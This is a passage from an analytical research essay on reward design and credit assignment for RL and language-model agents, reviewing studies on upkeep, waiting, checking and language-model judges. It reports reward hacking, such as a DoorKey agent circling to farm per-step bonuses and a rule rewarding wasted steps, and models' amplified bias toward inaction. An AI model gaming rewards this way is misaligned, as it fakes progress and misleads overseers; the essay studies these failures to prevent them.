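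Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LARM*, argue that this mechanism breaks down in long tasks. PPO usually judges an action by adding up the errors that follow it:

A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, limits how much later errors count. Li and colleagues consider a run in which the agent gets a tiny penalty at every step and a large reward R at the end. They reason that the critic's estimates settle so that δ is nearly zero at every step except the last, where it is about R. An action taken n steps before the end then receives only (γλ)ⁿR. With Wang and colleagues' values of 0.99 for γ and 0.95 for λ, an action taken 50 steps before the end receives about 5 per cent of R, and one taken 100 steps before the end receives about 0.2 per cent.

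This derivation underestimates the credit that drinking receives once the critic is well trained. Such a critic would predict the final reward and value a watered state above a thirsty one, so drinking would immediately produce a positive δ that λ would not shrink. But the derivation is a fair description of early training, when the critic has not yet learned that water matters. Almost all the credit for drinking then has to come directly from a distant reward, and very little of that credit reaches the drink.

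### When the agent still fails to learn it

A discount factor of 0.99 favours drinking in the example, but not when everything takes longer. Suppose that milestones come every 100 steps, that drinking takes 100 steps, and that the thirsty agent dies at step 500. At 0.99, pushing on returns 0.57 and drinking returns 0.21. The discount factor would have to exceed about 0.997 for drinking to win. ELLM's discount factor of 0.99 is high enough to favour drinking when the benefit comes within a hundred steps or so, but not when it comes after many hundreds.

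Learning can also be slow because the critic learns the value of water only from episodes in which the agent drank. If an untrained agent takes the right action half the time, it will get ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. If it takes the right action a quarter of the time, it will do so about once in a million. Drinking in Crafter is easier, since each drink helps a little. Building a complete wall before sleeping is closer to all-or-nothing, because a zombie can walk through a gap. Without extra reward, enlarging the DoorKey grid from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 cut the success rate from 99.8 to 2.3 per cent. With hand-written bonuses, agents succeeded every time, so the larger puzzle was within their ability.

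The value of drinking also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose a zombie usually kills the agent at step 50 whether or not it has drunk. Drinking then returns 2.83, less than the 3.74 from pushing on, because the agent misses a milestone and gains nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has to survive until step 70 before drinking returns more. Early in training, when agents die from many causes, the algorithm may therefore teach them not to drink. A judge that rewards fighting could help reverse this, since agents that survive their fights live long enough for food and water to matter, which would fit the longer lives of Motif's agents.

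Finally, a judge can reward a milestone so highly that the agent gets a higher return by reaching it and dying early. Suppose the milestone at step 10 is killing a monster that will leave before the agent finishes drinking, and the judge adds a bonus for the kill. With a discount factor of 0.99, pushing on gives the higher return only if the bonus exceeds 3.9, nearly four times the reward for an ordinary milestone, so a mild preference for kills would not be enough.

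Leaving upkeep unrewarded could be enough to make an agent neglect it when the agent has little future reward to lose by dying. Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode, so an agent that can manage six of them has little to lose by dying after the sixth. Dividing each reward by the cube of the number of times its message has appeared discourages farming, but it also reduces the return from surviving longer. If every milestone in the example brought the same message, pushing on would return 1.05 at a discount factor of 0.99, and drinking would return 0.95.

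### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

A designer could give the agent a reward for drinking, which would arrive at once and make the act easier to learn. The danger is that the agent will drink for the reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward avoids this. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

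F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves to a lower one. Over a whole episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … + γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)

Every term cancels except the first state's and the last state's, so the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence the state it starts in, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

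In the simplified Crafter, the potential could be the water level, from 0 to 9. At a discount factor of 0.99, a drink that raises the level from 5 to 6 adds 0.94 to the reward. Each step spent at 6 subtracts 0.06, and the step on which the level falls back to 5 subtracts 1.05. The agent therefore gains nothing overall by letting the water drop in order to drink again, unlike under a rule with a cut-off.

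But shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy neglects upkeep. At a discount factor of 0.9, the thirsty agent does best by pushing on and dying, and no choice of potential can change that. A plain bonus of about 1 for finishing the drink would change it, but would bring back the problem of farming. Shaping therefore helps an agent that would benefit from upkeep but is slow to discover it. If the agent's horizon is too short, it needs a higher discount factor or a different reward.

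A reward for reaching a captioned event generally lacks the guarantee, because the agent receives it on arrival and never has to give it back. Wang and colleagues show that a bonus that the agent can earn only once comes close. If the state includes a record of which milestones the agent has reached, the potential can be the sum of their bonuses:

Φ = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b_k m_k

When the agent reaches milestone i, mᵢ changes from 0 to 1 and the potential rises by the bonus bᵢ. They call the match approximate because the language model never computes a potential, leaves out the discount, and sometimes adds other terms, such as a penalty for standing still.

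Whether an agent learns upkeep also depends on what happens to its reward at death. Under exact shaping, the potential drops to zero when the agent dies, which cancels what the agent has earned from it. If the five milestones in the drinking example were shaping rewards on the way to some larger goal, the agent that died at step 50 would get a total of zero from them instead of 3.74. One-time bonuses let it keep the 3.74, so they can lead it to neglect survival, which exact shaping can't do. Letting it keep the reward is a fault only if the milestones are a means to something else. Crafter's achievements are the goal of the game, so an agent that unlocks five and dies has scored five.

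Bonuses at every step are further from the guarantee because they can make longer episodes more attractive, whatever the agent achieves. In one of Wang and colleagues' DoorKey runs, the language model wrote a reward function that gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time.

To prevent this, their prompt tells the model to use one-time bonuses instead of continuous rewards. A model that follows this instruction can reward the first drink but not the fourth, much as ELLM does. Their software also reports reward hacking if the average reward per episode is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20 per cent. A learner that earned 0.02 for each of 30 necessary drinks would trigger this warning if it had not yet learned to finish the task.

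### How far ahead Motif's judge looks

Klissarov and colleagues argue that Motif makes credit assignment easier because its judge rewards promising states as soon as the agent reaches them. An agent with a novelty bonus gets its reward on entering an unfamiliar room, and the algorithm must then trace that reward back to opening the door. Motif rewards opening the door directly. They describe this reward as "conceptually closer to a value function" and suggest that it may explain Motif's strong results, although they did not test that explanation separately.

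If the judge's scores were true state values, using them as a potential could reward upkeep in full. The reward for a step would become r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the advantage of the action, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. The drink would earn its share of the 3.55 immediately. The wall that a Crafter agent builds before it sleeps would also earn its reward immediately, because the chance of dying falls as soon as the wall is complete, even if no zombie ever comes.

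Motif's judge has much less information. Opening a door is usually good whatever condition the agent is in, so the judge can tell its value from the message alone, but the value of a meal depends on how hungry the agent is. Motif also uses the score itself as the reward, not the change in score from one state to the next, so an improvement in the agent's position earns no reward of its own unless a message reports it.

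The judge would also have to know how the agent will behave. Klissarov and colleagues say that a state is promising "under some intuitive assumption about a policy". An open door helps an agent that walks through it, and a meal helps an agent that will live long enough to need it. A language model that has read about competent players might overrate a meal for an agent that is about to lose a fight, whereas the suspected bias is to underrate upkeep.

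In the published ranking, the judge seems to take later consequences into account when the message itself suggests a next step, as the messages about an opening door and an uneaten corpse do. It did not do so for the orange, which may have been life-saving.

### Language models as credit assigners

Other researchers have asked language models to assign credit more directly. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model should divide a task into subgoals and reward the agent for completing each one. They tested whether models could recognise a completed subgoal in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack. In the task they chose, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a reward in the next room.

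The researchers collected 256 single steps from random play. A third showed the agent picking up the key, a third showed it unlocking the door, and the rest showed neither. A person labelled the same steps for comparison. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of completed subgoals it finds. When the prompt named the two subgoals, the best model scored 0.74 with the full game screen and 0.78 with only the area around the agent. When the models had to propose subgoals themselves, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.82 and 0.83 respectively.

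These scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering "yes" would score 0.80. With the full screen and its own subgoals, Llama 3 answered "yes" for 66 of the 85 steps in which the person saw no subgoal completed. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because the models often proposed subgoals such as going to an object, while the reference answers counted only the key and the door. The test therefore treats credit for walking toward the key as an error, so it does not show that models credit routine steps. The researchers also trained no agents, and their task involves neither hunger nor danger.

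Wang and colleagues trained agents on reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote as code. After a 500-episode trial, Claude received the results, a description of common faults, and any software warnings, and could then revise its function up to three times. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No extra reward | Model's first function | After revision | Researchers' own bonuses |
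|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 by 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key and get through a corridor of rooms) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap (reach a goal without touching lava) | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| FourRooms (find a goal in a set of rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the larger DoorKey puzzle, bonuses for milestones were enough for the agent to learn the steps between them. Ordinary learning carried the credit to those steps, so the model did not have to assign it. This supports the view that upkeep can go unrewarded if the milestones that depend on it come soon enough. But none of these agents has a recurring need, such as thirst. LavaGap at least requires caution, and there the model's first reward function was no better than having no extra reward, while the revised functions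 raised success by about 24 points. Extra reward can also do harm, as in FourRooms, where agents did best without any.

Much of the success depended on the descriptions of faults. When the researchers gave the model only the numbers from the trial and asked for an improvement, success fell to 68.6 per cent in the larger DoorKey puzzle and 11.5 per cent in KeyCorridor. Restoring the general list of faults, without warnings about the particular function, raised it to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. The list covers bonuses that outweigh the real goal, misunderstandings of the game's code, and bonuses that are too small. It doesn't include necessary steps that the function omits, so the model might not look for them. Researchers could easily test adding that fault to the list in a game where agents have to eat.

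They also tested reward functions with and without captions, which are short descriptions of events such as picking up a key. In a smaller rerun of KeyCorridor, with five runs for each version, agents succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time when the functions had captions and 86.8 per cent when they did not. The model wrote new functions for each version, and results varied a lot between runs, so chance may explain part of the gap. The result is still evidence against assuming that fuller descriptions of events will improve the reward.

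The clearest evidence that credit for uneventful steps matters comes from Li and colleagues, who trained an agent in Minecraft. Its actions are whole skills, such as searching for a tree or chopping one down. After each action, a language model acting as referee compares what the agent was carrying, and the resources around it, with the situation before. The referee then chooses one of four verdicts:

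- The action was correct and helped.
- The action was correct but did not help.
- The action was wrong but did no harm.
- The action was wrong and did harm.

The first two earn a positive reward, which is larger for an action that helped, and the last two earn a penalty. An agent that looks for a tree and finds none can still get a small reward for looking. Li and colleagues compared this with a simpler referee that checked only whether the outcome was positive, and so penalised the fruitless search. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent obtained each item.

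| Reward | Stick | Wooden sword | Stone sword | Iron sword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's reward only | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Plus verdicts from LLaVA-7B, a small model | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Plus a GPT-4 referee that looks only at outcomes | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Plus a GPT-4 referee with all four verdicts | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The advantage of the fuller verdicts grows with the length of the task. For the stick, success rose by about a sixth. For the iron sword, it rose from 2 attempts in 30 to 8, still a small number. The results also suggest that GPT-4 can recognise a sensible action that achieved nothing, as long as the question separates the choice from its result. Searching without success resembles checking, so the agent does get credit for one kind of routine step. It may not get credit for upkeep, because the referee is given the agent's possessions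 and surroundings but not its health or hunger. Two other tasks in the study are to obtain beef and mutton, but there food is the goal, not a means of staying alive.

In another approach, a language model chooses what to measure and leaves the weighting to data. Qu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Latent Reward*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2025, consider tasks that give a single reward at the end of an episode. GPT-4o writes a program that turns each moment into about five scores, such as a robot's height or stability. A small network, f, then learns to convert these scores into a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up to the final one. Its training minimises

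(R − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))²

where R is the final reward and φ(sₜ, aₜ) is the set of scores for step t. The language model never says how much a meal is worth compared with a kill. As long as its program measures food at all, the network can discover from the results that food matters.

On four simulated robot tasks, the method beat earlier ways of dividing up a final reward, and on some tasks its agents did better than agents trained on the environment's own step-by-step rewards. For the task of getting a humanoid robot to stand up, GPT-4o's program included measures of stability that the task's own reward lacked. Balancing is a kind of upkeep because the robot has to do it continuously, so routine steps did receive credit in this experiment.

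Drinking would be a harder case. Qu and colleagues made each final reward by adding up rewards for individual steps, so every step had its own contribution for the network to recover. A drink adds nothing to the total when it happens and contributes only through later milestones. The network could still learn that episodes with plenty of water tend to earn more, but part of that correlation could arise because agents that fight well live longer and so drink more.

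Credit can also come from looking back after the task is over. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, build on a method that compares two probabilities. One is the chance that the agent takes an action in a given state. The other is the chance that it took the action, given how the episode ended. The credit for the action is

ρ × γᵀ⁻ᵗ × R, where ρ = (chance given the ending) / (chance beforehand)

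Suppose an agent drinks in one episode out of five, and every episode that reaches step 200 is one of those. For the episodes that reach step 200, ρ is 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the drink gets five times its ordinary credit. In its exact form, the method therefore identifies necessary upkeep without a judgment of whether drinking is interesting.

Tan and colleagues apply the method to language-model agents, for which the exact probabilities can't be obtained. They show the model the successful ending and calculate the probability it assigns to the words of each action it took. They then divide this by the average for all actions in the episode, whereas the exact method divides by the action's probability before the ending was known. An action therefore gets extra credit if its wording is more predictable than the episode's average, whether or not it made success more likely. A predictable routine action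 could get more credit than a necessary but unexpected one.

The method raised success from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent in ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, over GRPO, a standard method that gives every action in an episode the same credit. A variant that also spreads credit to neighbouring steps reached 96.9 per cent in ALFWorld, which suggests that the steps around a decisive action should get some of its credit. But spreading credit to neighbouring steps would not reward a drink taken hundreds of steps before the decisive action.

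The agents also took fewer steps, about 5.8 per task in WebShop compared with about 7.8 with GRPO. Tan and colleagues call an action redundant if the model, given the ending, assigns the action's wording a probability of 0.9 or less. The share of such actions fell during training while success rose, so most of the steps that disappeared were probably wasteful.

Some of these actions may have been checks, however. Once the right product is known, reading the description of another one looks pointless, although the agent could not have had that information beforehand. Tan and colleagues' method reduces this problem by removing negative hindsight credit from successful episodes. A check that preceded a success therefore gets less reward than the purchase that followed it, but is not penalized.

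## Do current models recognise the worth of waiting, checking and doing nothing?

Most of the judges in the Crafter and NetHack experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may rank events differently. But most of the newer evidence comes from models that act or give advice rather than score another agent's behaviour, and results for one role may not hold for the other. An acting model may wait because its instructions specify the reward for waiting, while the same model, judging a caption that reads only "You wait", would have little basis for a score. A model could also rate a check as useful and still skip it when choosing its own next step.

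### Holding out for a larger reward

The simplest test of waiting offers a small reward now or a larger one later. In a Stanford experiment, psychologists gave children this choice with treats such as marshmallows. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) gave it to agents run by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. Over 20 simulated minutes, a message tells the agent how much time has passed, and the agent must answer either "I eat the marshmallow" or "I wait". Eating earns 1 and ends the game for that agent, while waiting until the end earns 2.

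The researchers ran 19,200 agents under 64 combinations of conditions. They varied whether agents could see each other's choices and whether questioning themselves before answering was required or optional. They also gave most agents a character with an age (child, adult or senior) and an appetite for sweets.

Overall, 75.9 per cent of agents waited to the end. The other 24.1 per cent ate, more than half of them at the first opportunity. The table shows how each condition changed the odds of eating in any given minute (the chance of eating divided by the chance of not eating).

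| Condition | Compared with | Odds of eating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a child | Playing an adult | 66.3 |
| Playing a senior | Playing an adult | 7.55 |
| Having to question itself | Being free to do so | 1.42 |
| Not seeing other agents | Seeing their choices | 0.78 |
| No stated appetite | Craving sweets | 0.19 |
| Neutral about sweets | Craving sweets | 0.03 |

Nearly every agent held out when the researchers removed both age and appetite from the characters, so the characters seem to explain most of the eating. An agent told to be a child who craves sweets is arguably playing its part well when it gives in. Requiring agents to question themselves made them slightly less patient, with 74.1 per cent holding out against 77.6 per cent when questioning was optional. Manakina and colleagues suggest that deliberating early may draw attention to the temptation.

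The result shows that a small model can choose to wait when waiting is one of two permitted answers and has a fixed payoff. A Crafter agent guarding a sapling has neither a two-way choice nor a fixed payoff, and ELLM's prompt did not let the judge suggest standing still. The marshmallow experiment is also famous, and most accounts of it praise the children who waited, so reporting bias may have helped the model choose to wait. Manakina and colleagues tested only one model on one task, and did not have a model judge another agent's waiting.

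The agents also did not learn their patience from the reward, because the researchers did no training. An agent trained on this reward would prefer to wait at the start only if 2γ²⁰ > 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.966.

### Waiting as a second objective

An agent can learn when to wait without anyone judging its waiting. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) gave agents extra actions that commit them to doing nothing for a set number of steps, such as 5 or 15, without observing their surroundings. The tasks included cooking soup, brewing coffee and playing the video game Pong. In most tasks, the agent loses 1 point of task reward for each step before the goal, so needless delay lowers its reward. A separate penalty of 1 applies to each decision, and a 15-step wait counts as one decision.

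Watson and colleagues count task reward and the number of decisions separately. They rank one policy above another if it earns more task reward, or if it earns the same task reward with fewer decisions. They call this a lexicographic ordering because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

The obvious alternative is to add the two rewards together, multiplying the waiting reward by a weight λ. The trouble is finding the right weight. In the soup task, the trained agent finishes in 33 steps and waits for 5 steps twice, which makes 25 decisions. It doesn't take the 15-step wait, because it uses some of the cooking time to fetch a dish. Watson and colleagues calculate that any policy with a 15-step wait needs at least 37 steps. Suppose that one such policy takes exactly 37 steps and never waits otherwise, so that it makes 23 decisions.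 The weighted sum favours this slower policy when

37 + 23λ < 33 + 25λ

which is true for any λ above 2. The agent would then serve the soup late in order to wait longer. With a weight of 0, it would have no reason to prefer one long wait to many short decisions. Watson and colleagues tried eight weights for the comparison and picked the best for each task. Their own method needs no weight, and multiplying the waiting reward by ten would make no difference to which policy is best.

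The agents with two objectives did about as well at the tasks as agents that could not commit to long waits, and they waited about as much as the best weighted agents. When waiting was added to agents that had already learned Pong and pole-balancing, they kept perfect scores while waiting for well over half their steps. In a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, even short waits hurt performance.

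These experiments don't use language models. The learners are tables of values and small neural networks, and a fixed rule counts the decisions. The experiments are therefore about how to build a reward, and they don't show whether language models recognise the worth of waiting.

The kind of waiting matters too. Soup cooks unattended, and the agents could see how many steps remained until it was ready. A sapling in Crafter may need defending, and an agent that commits to 15 steps without looking could miss a zombie. Crafter's captions also leave out the plant's age, and Watson and colleagues expect their method to work well only when the agent can observe everything relevant.

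Still, the ordering might prevent reward farming. If a designer ranked a reward for repeated drinking below the game's own reward, an agent could never gain by giving up achievements to stay at the lake. But a reward that only breaks ties could not make an agent drink if the agent had not learned that drinking leads to achievements. Watson and colleagues did not test upkeep.

### Moral advice and the preference for doing nothing

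Language models often prefer inaction when they give moral advice, which one would not expect if they generally favoured eventful choices. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Both groups answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models showed stronger omission bias than the people did. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting.

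Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose to help others about half the time when helping required action, and 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

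A preference for the word "no" may explain part of the effect. In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, most models tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded to reverse its meaning. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. This bias may not carry over to judging events in games, because in Pignatelli and colleagues' MiniHack test, Llama 3 said "yes" far too often when asked whether a step had completed a subgoal.

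In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both, but the version before fine-tuning showed neither, and nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The researchers conclude that chatbot fine-tuning probably produces the biases. Reporting bias comes from the text that a model learns from before fine-tuning, so a chat model used as a judge, as Llama 2 was in Motif, could have all three.

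*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used more dilemmas and newer models. It presented each dilemma in two versions to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular outcome. In one example, a deer is in pain after being hit by a car. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if asked, and in the second, the friend will do it unless stopped. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" to asking and "no" to stopping. Someone who answers "no" to both prefers inaction whatever the outcome, and someone who answers "yes" to both prefers action.

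The table shows how often eight of the 13 models gave each inconsistent pair of answers across 218 dilemmas.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |
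| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Most models leaned towards inaction, but Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o leaned towards action. Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in three families, and in each family the larger model less often chose inaction in both versions. For Llama 3.1, the share fell from 49.1 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 11.0 per cent with 70 billion.

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the dilemmas. They asked a language model to answer as a follower of each of five moral philosophies, and kept the dilemmas on which those answers conflicted. The five models in the supplementary test, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, chose inaction in both versions an average of 16.6 per cent of the time on the selected dilemmas, but 7.5 per cent on a random sample from the wider pool.

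Prompts also made a large difference. When Lee and colleagues told their eight main models to think step by step, the average rate of inaction in both versions fell from 30.0 to 14.0 per cent, while action in both rose from 6.2 to 14.3 per cent. Gemma 3 12B changed most, with inaction falling from 55.0 to 9.6 per cent and action rising from 0.9 to 23.4 per cent. Motif's judge also wrote an analysis before choosing, so a model's preference for action or inaction when it answers at once may be a poor guide to how it would judge.

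It's also unclear what omission bias would do in a game. Inaction in these dilemmas means letting events take their course, and a NetHack character whose player does that eventually starves. A judge with omission bias might approve of waiting and avoiding a fight but undervalue eating, which is an action. Language models can also favour activity in other settings, as with the judges that preferred agents making unnecessary tool calls. The moral studies are good evidence against a general preference for action, but the models in them were deciding or advising rather than scoring someone else's behaviour.

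### How judges score checks by software and web agents

Software agents often check their work by running tests, rereading files and confirming that a change has worked. Rewarding only visible progress would discourage this, even if no language model were judging.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, train agents to fix bugs with a reward that no language model judges. The reward starts from a score for the current state of the work:

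Φ = 0.05 × N + 0.2 × V

N measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and opened. V is the share of failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty for breaking tests that used to pass. The reward for each step is the change in Φ, so the agent is rewarded for opening a relevant file the first time but not for rereading it. Running a test doesn't change the code, so it can't change V, which the training system computes by running the tests itself in a copy of the project. The list of relevant files comes from the dataset or the reference solution, so the agent also gets no reward for opening a file that isn't on the list and ruling it out as the cause of the bug.

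These rules stop agents from collecting reward by reopening the same file or by breaking code and then repairing it. To credit the steps that prepare for a success, Cui and colleagues add a fifth of the later rewards to each step, multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay. Suppose that an edit fixes all the failing tests and earns 0.2. A test run just before it, which showed the agent where the bug was, earns

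0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036

An idle step in the same place would earn 0.036 too. If the agent reruns the test after the edit to confirm that the fix works, and nothing changes afterwards, that check earns no process reward. It still gets the same share of credit for the whole run as every other step. Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements on bug fixing and on writing whole projects, so a reward can be useful even if it scores a good check and an idle step the same. A language-model judge could in principle distinguish the two.

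Judges of agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing are meant to recognise the worth of waiting, checking and doing nothing. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge that looks through the record of a run and puts each step into one of nine classes, six of which count as correct. Each class has a fixed score, so how much a correct but routine step earns depends partly on the scores the designers chose and partly on how the judge classifies the step.

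In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), a model scores individual actions and then adjusts the scores for groups of steps that serve the same subgoal. In one example, an agent searching a settings menu opens the "Site settings" page and then presses the back arrow. The model rated the back arrow as useful and efficient because it undid a wrong turn, even though it made no visible progress. It marked a later detour into "Privacy guide" as redundant because the agent's earlier search had already shown that the setting was not there. When the agent declared the task finished too early, that step scored 0.

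In one example from the same work, the model misread which of two dates was later and so gave the wrong score to a click on an invoice. A judge often has to repeat a check, including reading the small details, to decide whether it was right.

Some scoring rules directly discourage checking and stopping. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trains agents to propose research ideas. A language model rates each action before the final write-up from 1 to 5 on whether it covered new ground and on what it contributed. The system converts each rating s to (s − 3)/2, which ranges from −1 to 1, and averages the two results. A repeated check that covers no new ground gets −1 for exploration, and with a contribution rating of 3, its average is −0.5.

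Every available action that the agent doesn't use scores −1. Suppose that an agent may take ten actions, has taken six that score 0.5 each, and is ready to write. If unused actions enter the average with the rest, stopping gives

(6 × 0.5 − 4) / 10 = −0.1

Four more redundant actions at −0.5 each would raise the average to 0.1. The agent therefore scores higher by wasting its remaining steps than by stopping, even though the judge marks those steps as redundant. This rule may suit a system meant to encourage exploration, but in another task it would teach an agent to keep busy.

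Designers can also tell a judge to value checking. *Orchard* (2026) starts from the problem that a final test can't distinguish a sound fix from a lucky one. Its judge reads the whole record and scores from 0 to 1 how carefully the agent verified its work, for example by writing a test that reproduces the bug and by taking failures seriously. The instructions tell the judge not to mark agents down for differing from the reference solution. The judge in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also scores finished runs, using a weighted list of criteria and considering how the agent located the fault, inspected the code, edited it and validated the result. Both judges can give credit for checking, but neither gives each check its own score that could be compared with the score for an edit.

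The closest comparison is still from ALFWorld, where JEV scored milestones well above other actions when asked about contribution, but the milestones may really have contributed more. To show that a judge undervalues routine steps, researchers would have to compare routine and milestone steps of equal worth, and no study appears to have done this.

One reason is the amount of computation required. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that the effect of a single step on a coding task is hard to measure with a feasible number of replays, and that methods which assign credit from the record alone rely heavily on what happened later. To detect reliably that a step raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, a researcher would need about 1,570 runs with the step and as many without it. Cui and colleagues' agents averaged about 47 turns per run, at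 5.6 seconds of generation per turn. At that rate, replaying the runs from a step halfway through would take more than 100 hours of generation.

### A direct test

The comparison would take less compute in Crafter, because a small trained agent plays it quickly and the game's state can be saved. A researcher would save the state at many points in recorded games, then replay from each point with different next actions, letting the same agent play on to the end. The average number of achievements that follow an action measures its worth for that agent. If the number of achievements has a standard deviation of about two, 800 replays of each action would measure the difference between two actions with a standard error of 0.1.

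The judge would then score the same actions. The researcher would fit

score = a + b × worth + c × routine

where "routine" is 1 for upkeep, checking or waiting and 0 for a milestone. If c is clearly negative, the judge gives routine actions lower scores than milestones of the same worth, which is the suspected skew. The set should include useless routine actions, such as drinking at full water, so that a judge can't do well simply by praising every drink. It should also include worthless milestones, such as a second table that the agent never uses.

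The captions should be similar in length because Motif's judge tended to prefer longer messages. If c is negative, the researcher could look for the cause by repeating the scoring with fuller captions or a different question.

One step spent beside a sapling has almost no measurable worth, so the test should compare longer stretches, such as 100 steps of guarding the plant and 100 steps of mining or fighting. The judge should see a description of each whole stretch.

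The researcher could also use the same saved moments to test judgement separately from action, by asking the model that scored the actions to choose one itself with the same information. If it gives the fourth drink a high score but goes for the diamond while thirsty, a reward built from its scores might still train another agent to drink.
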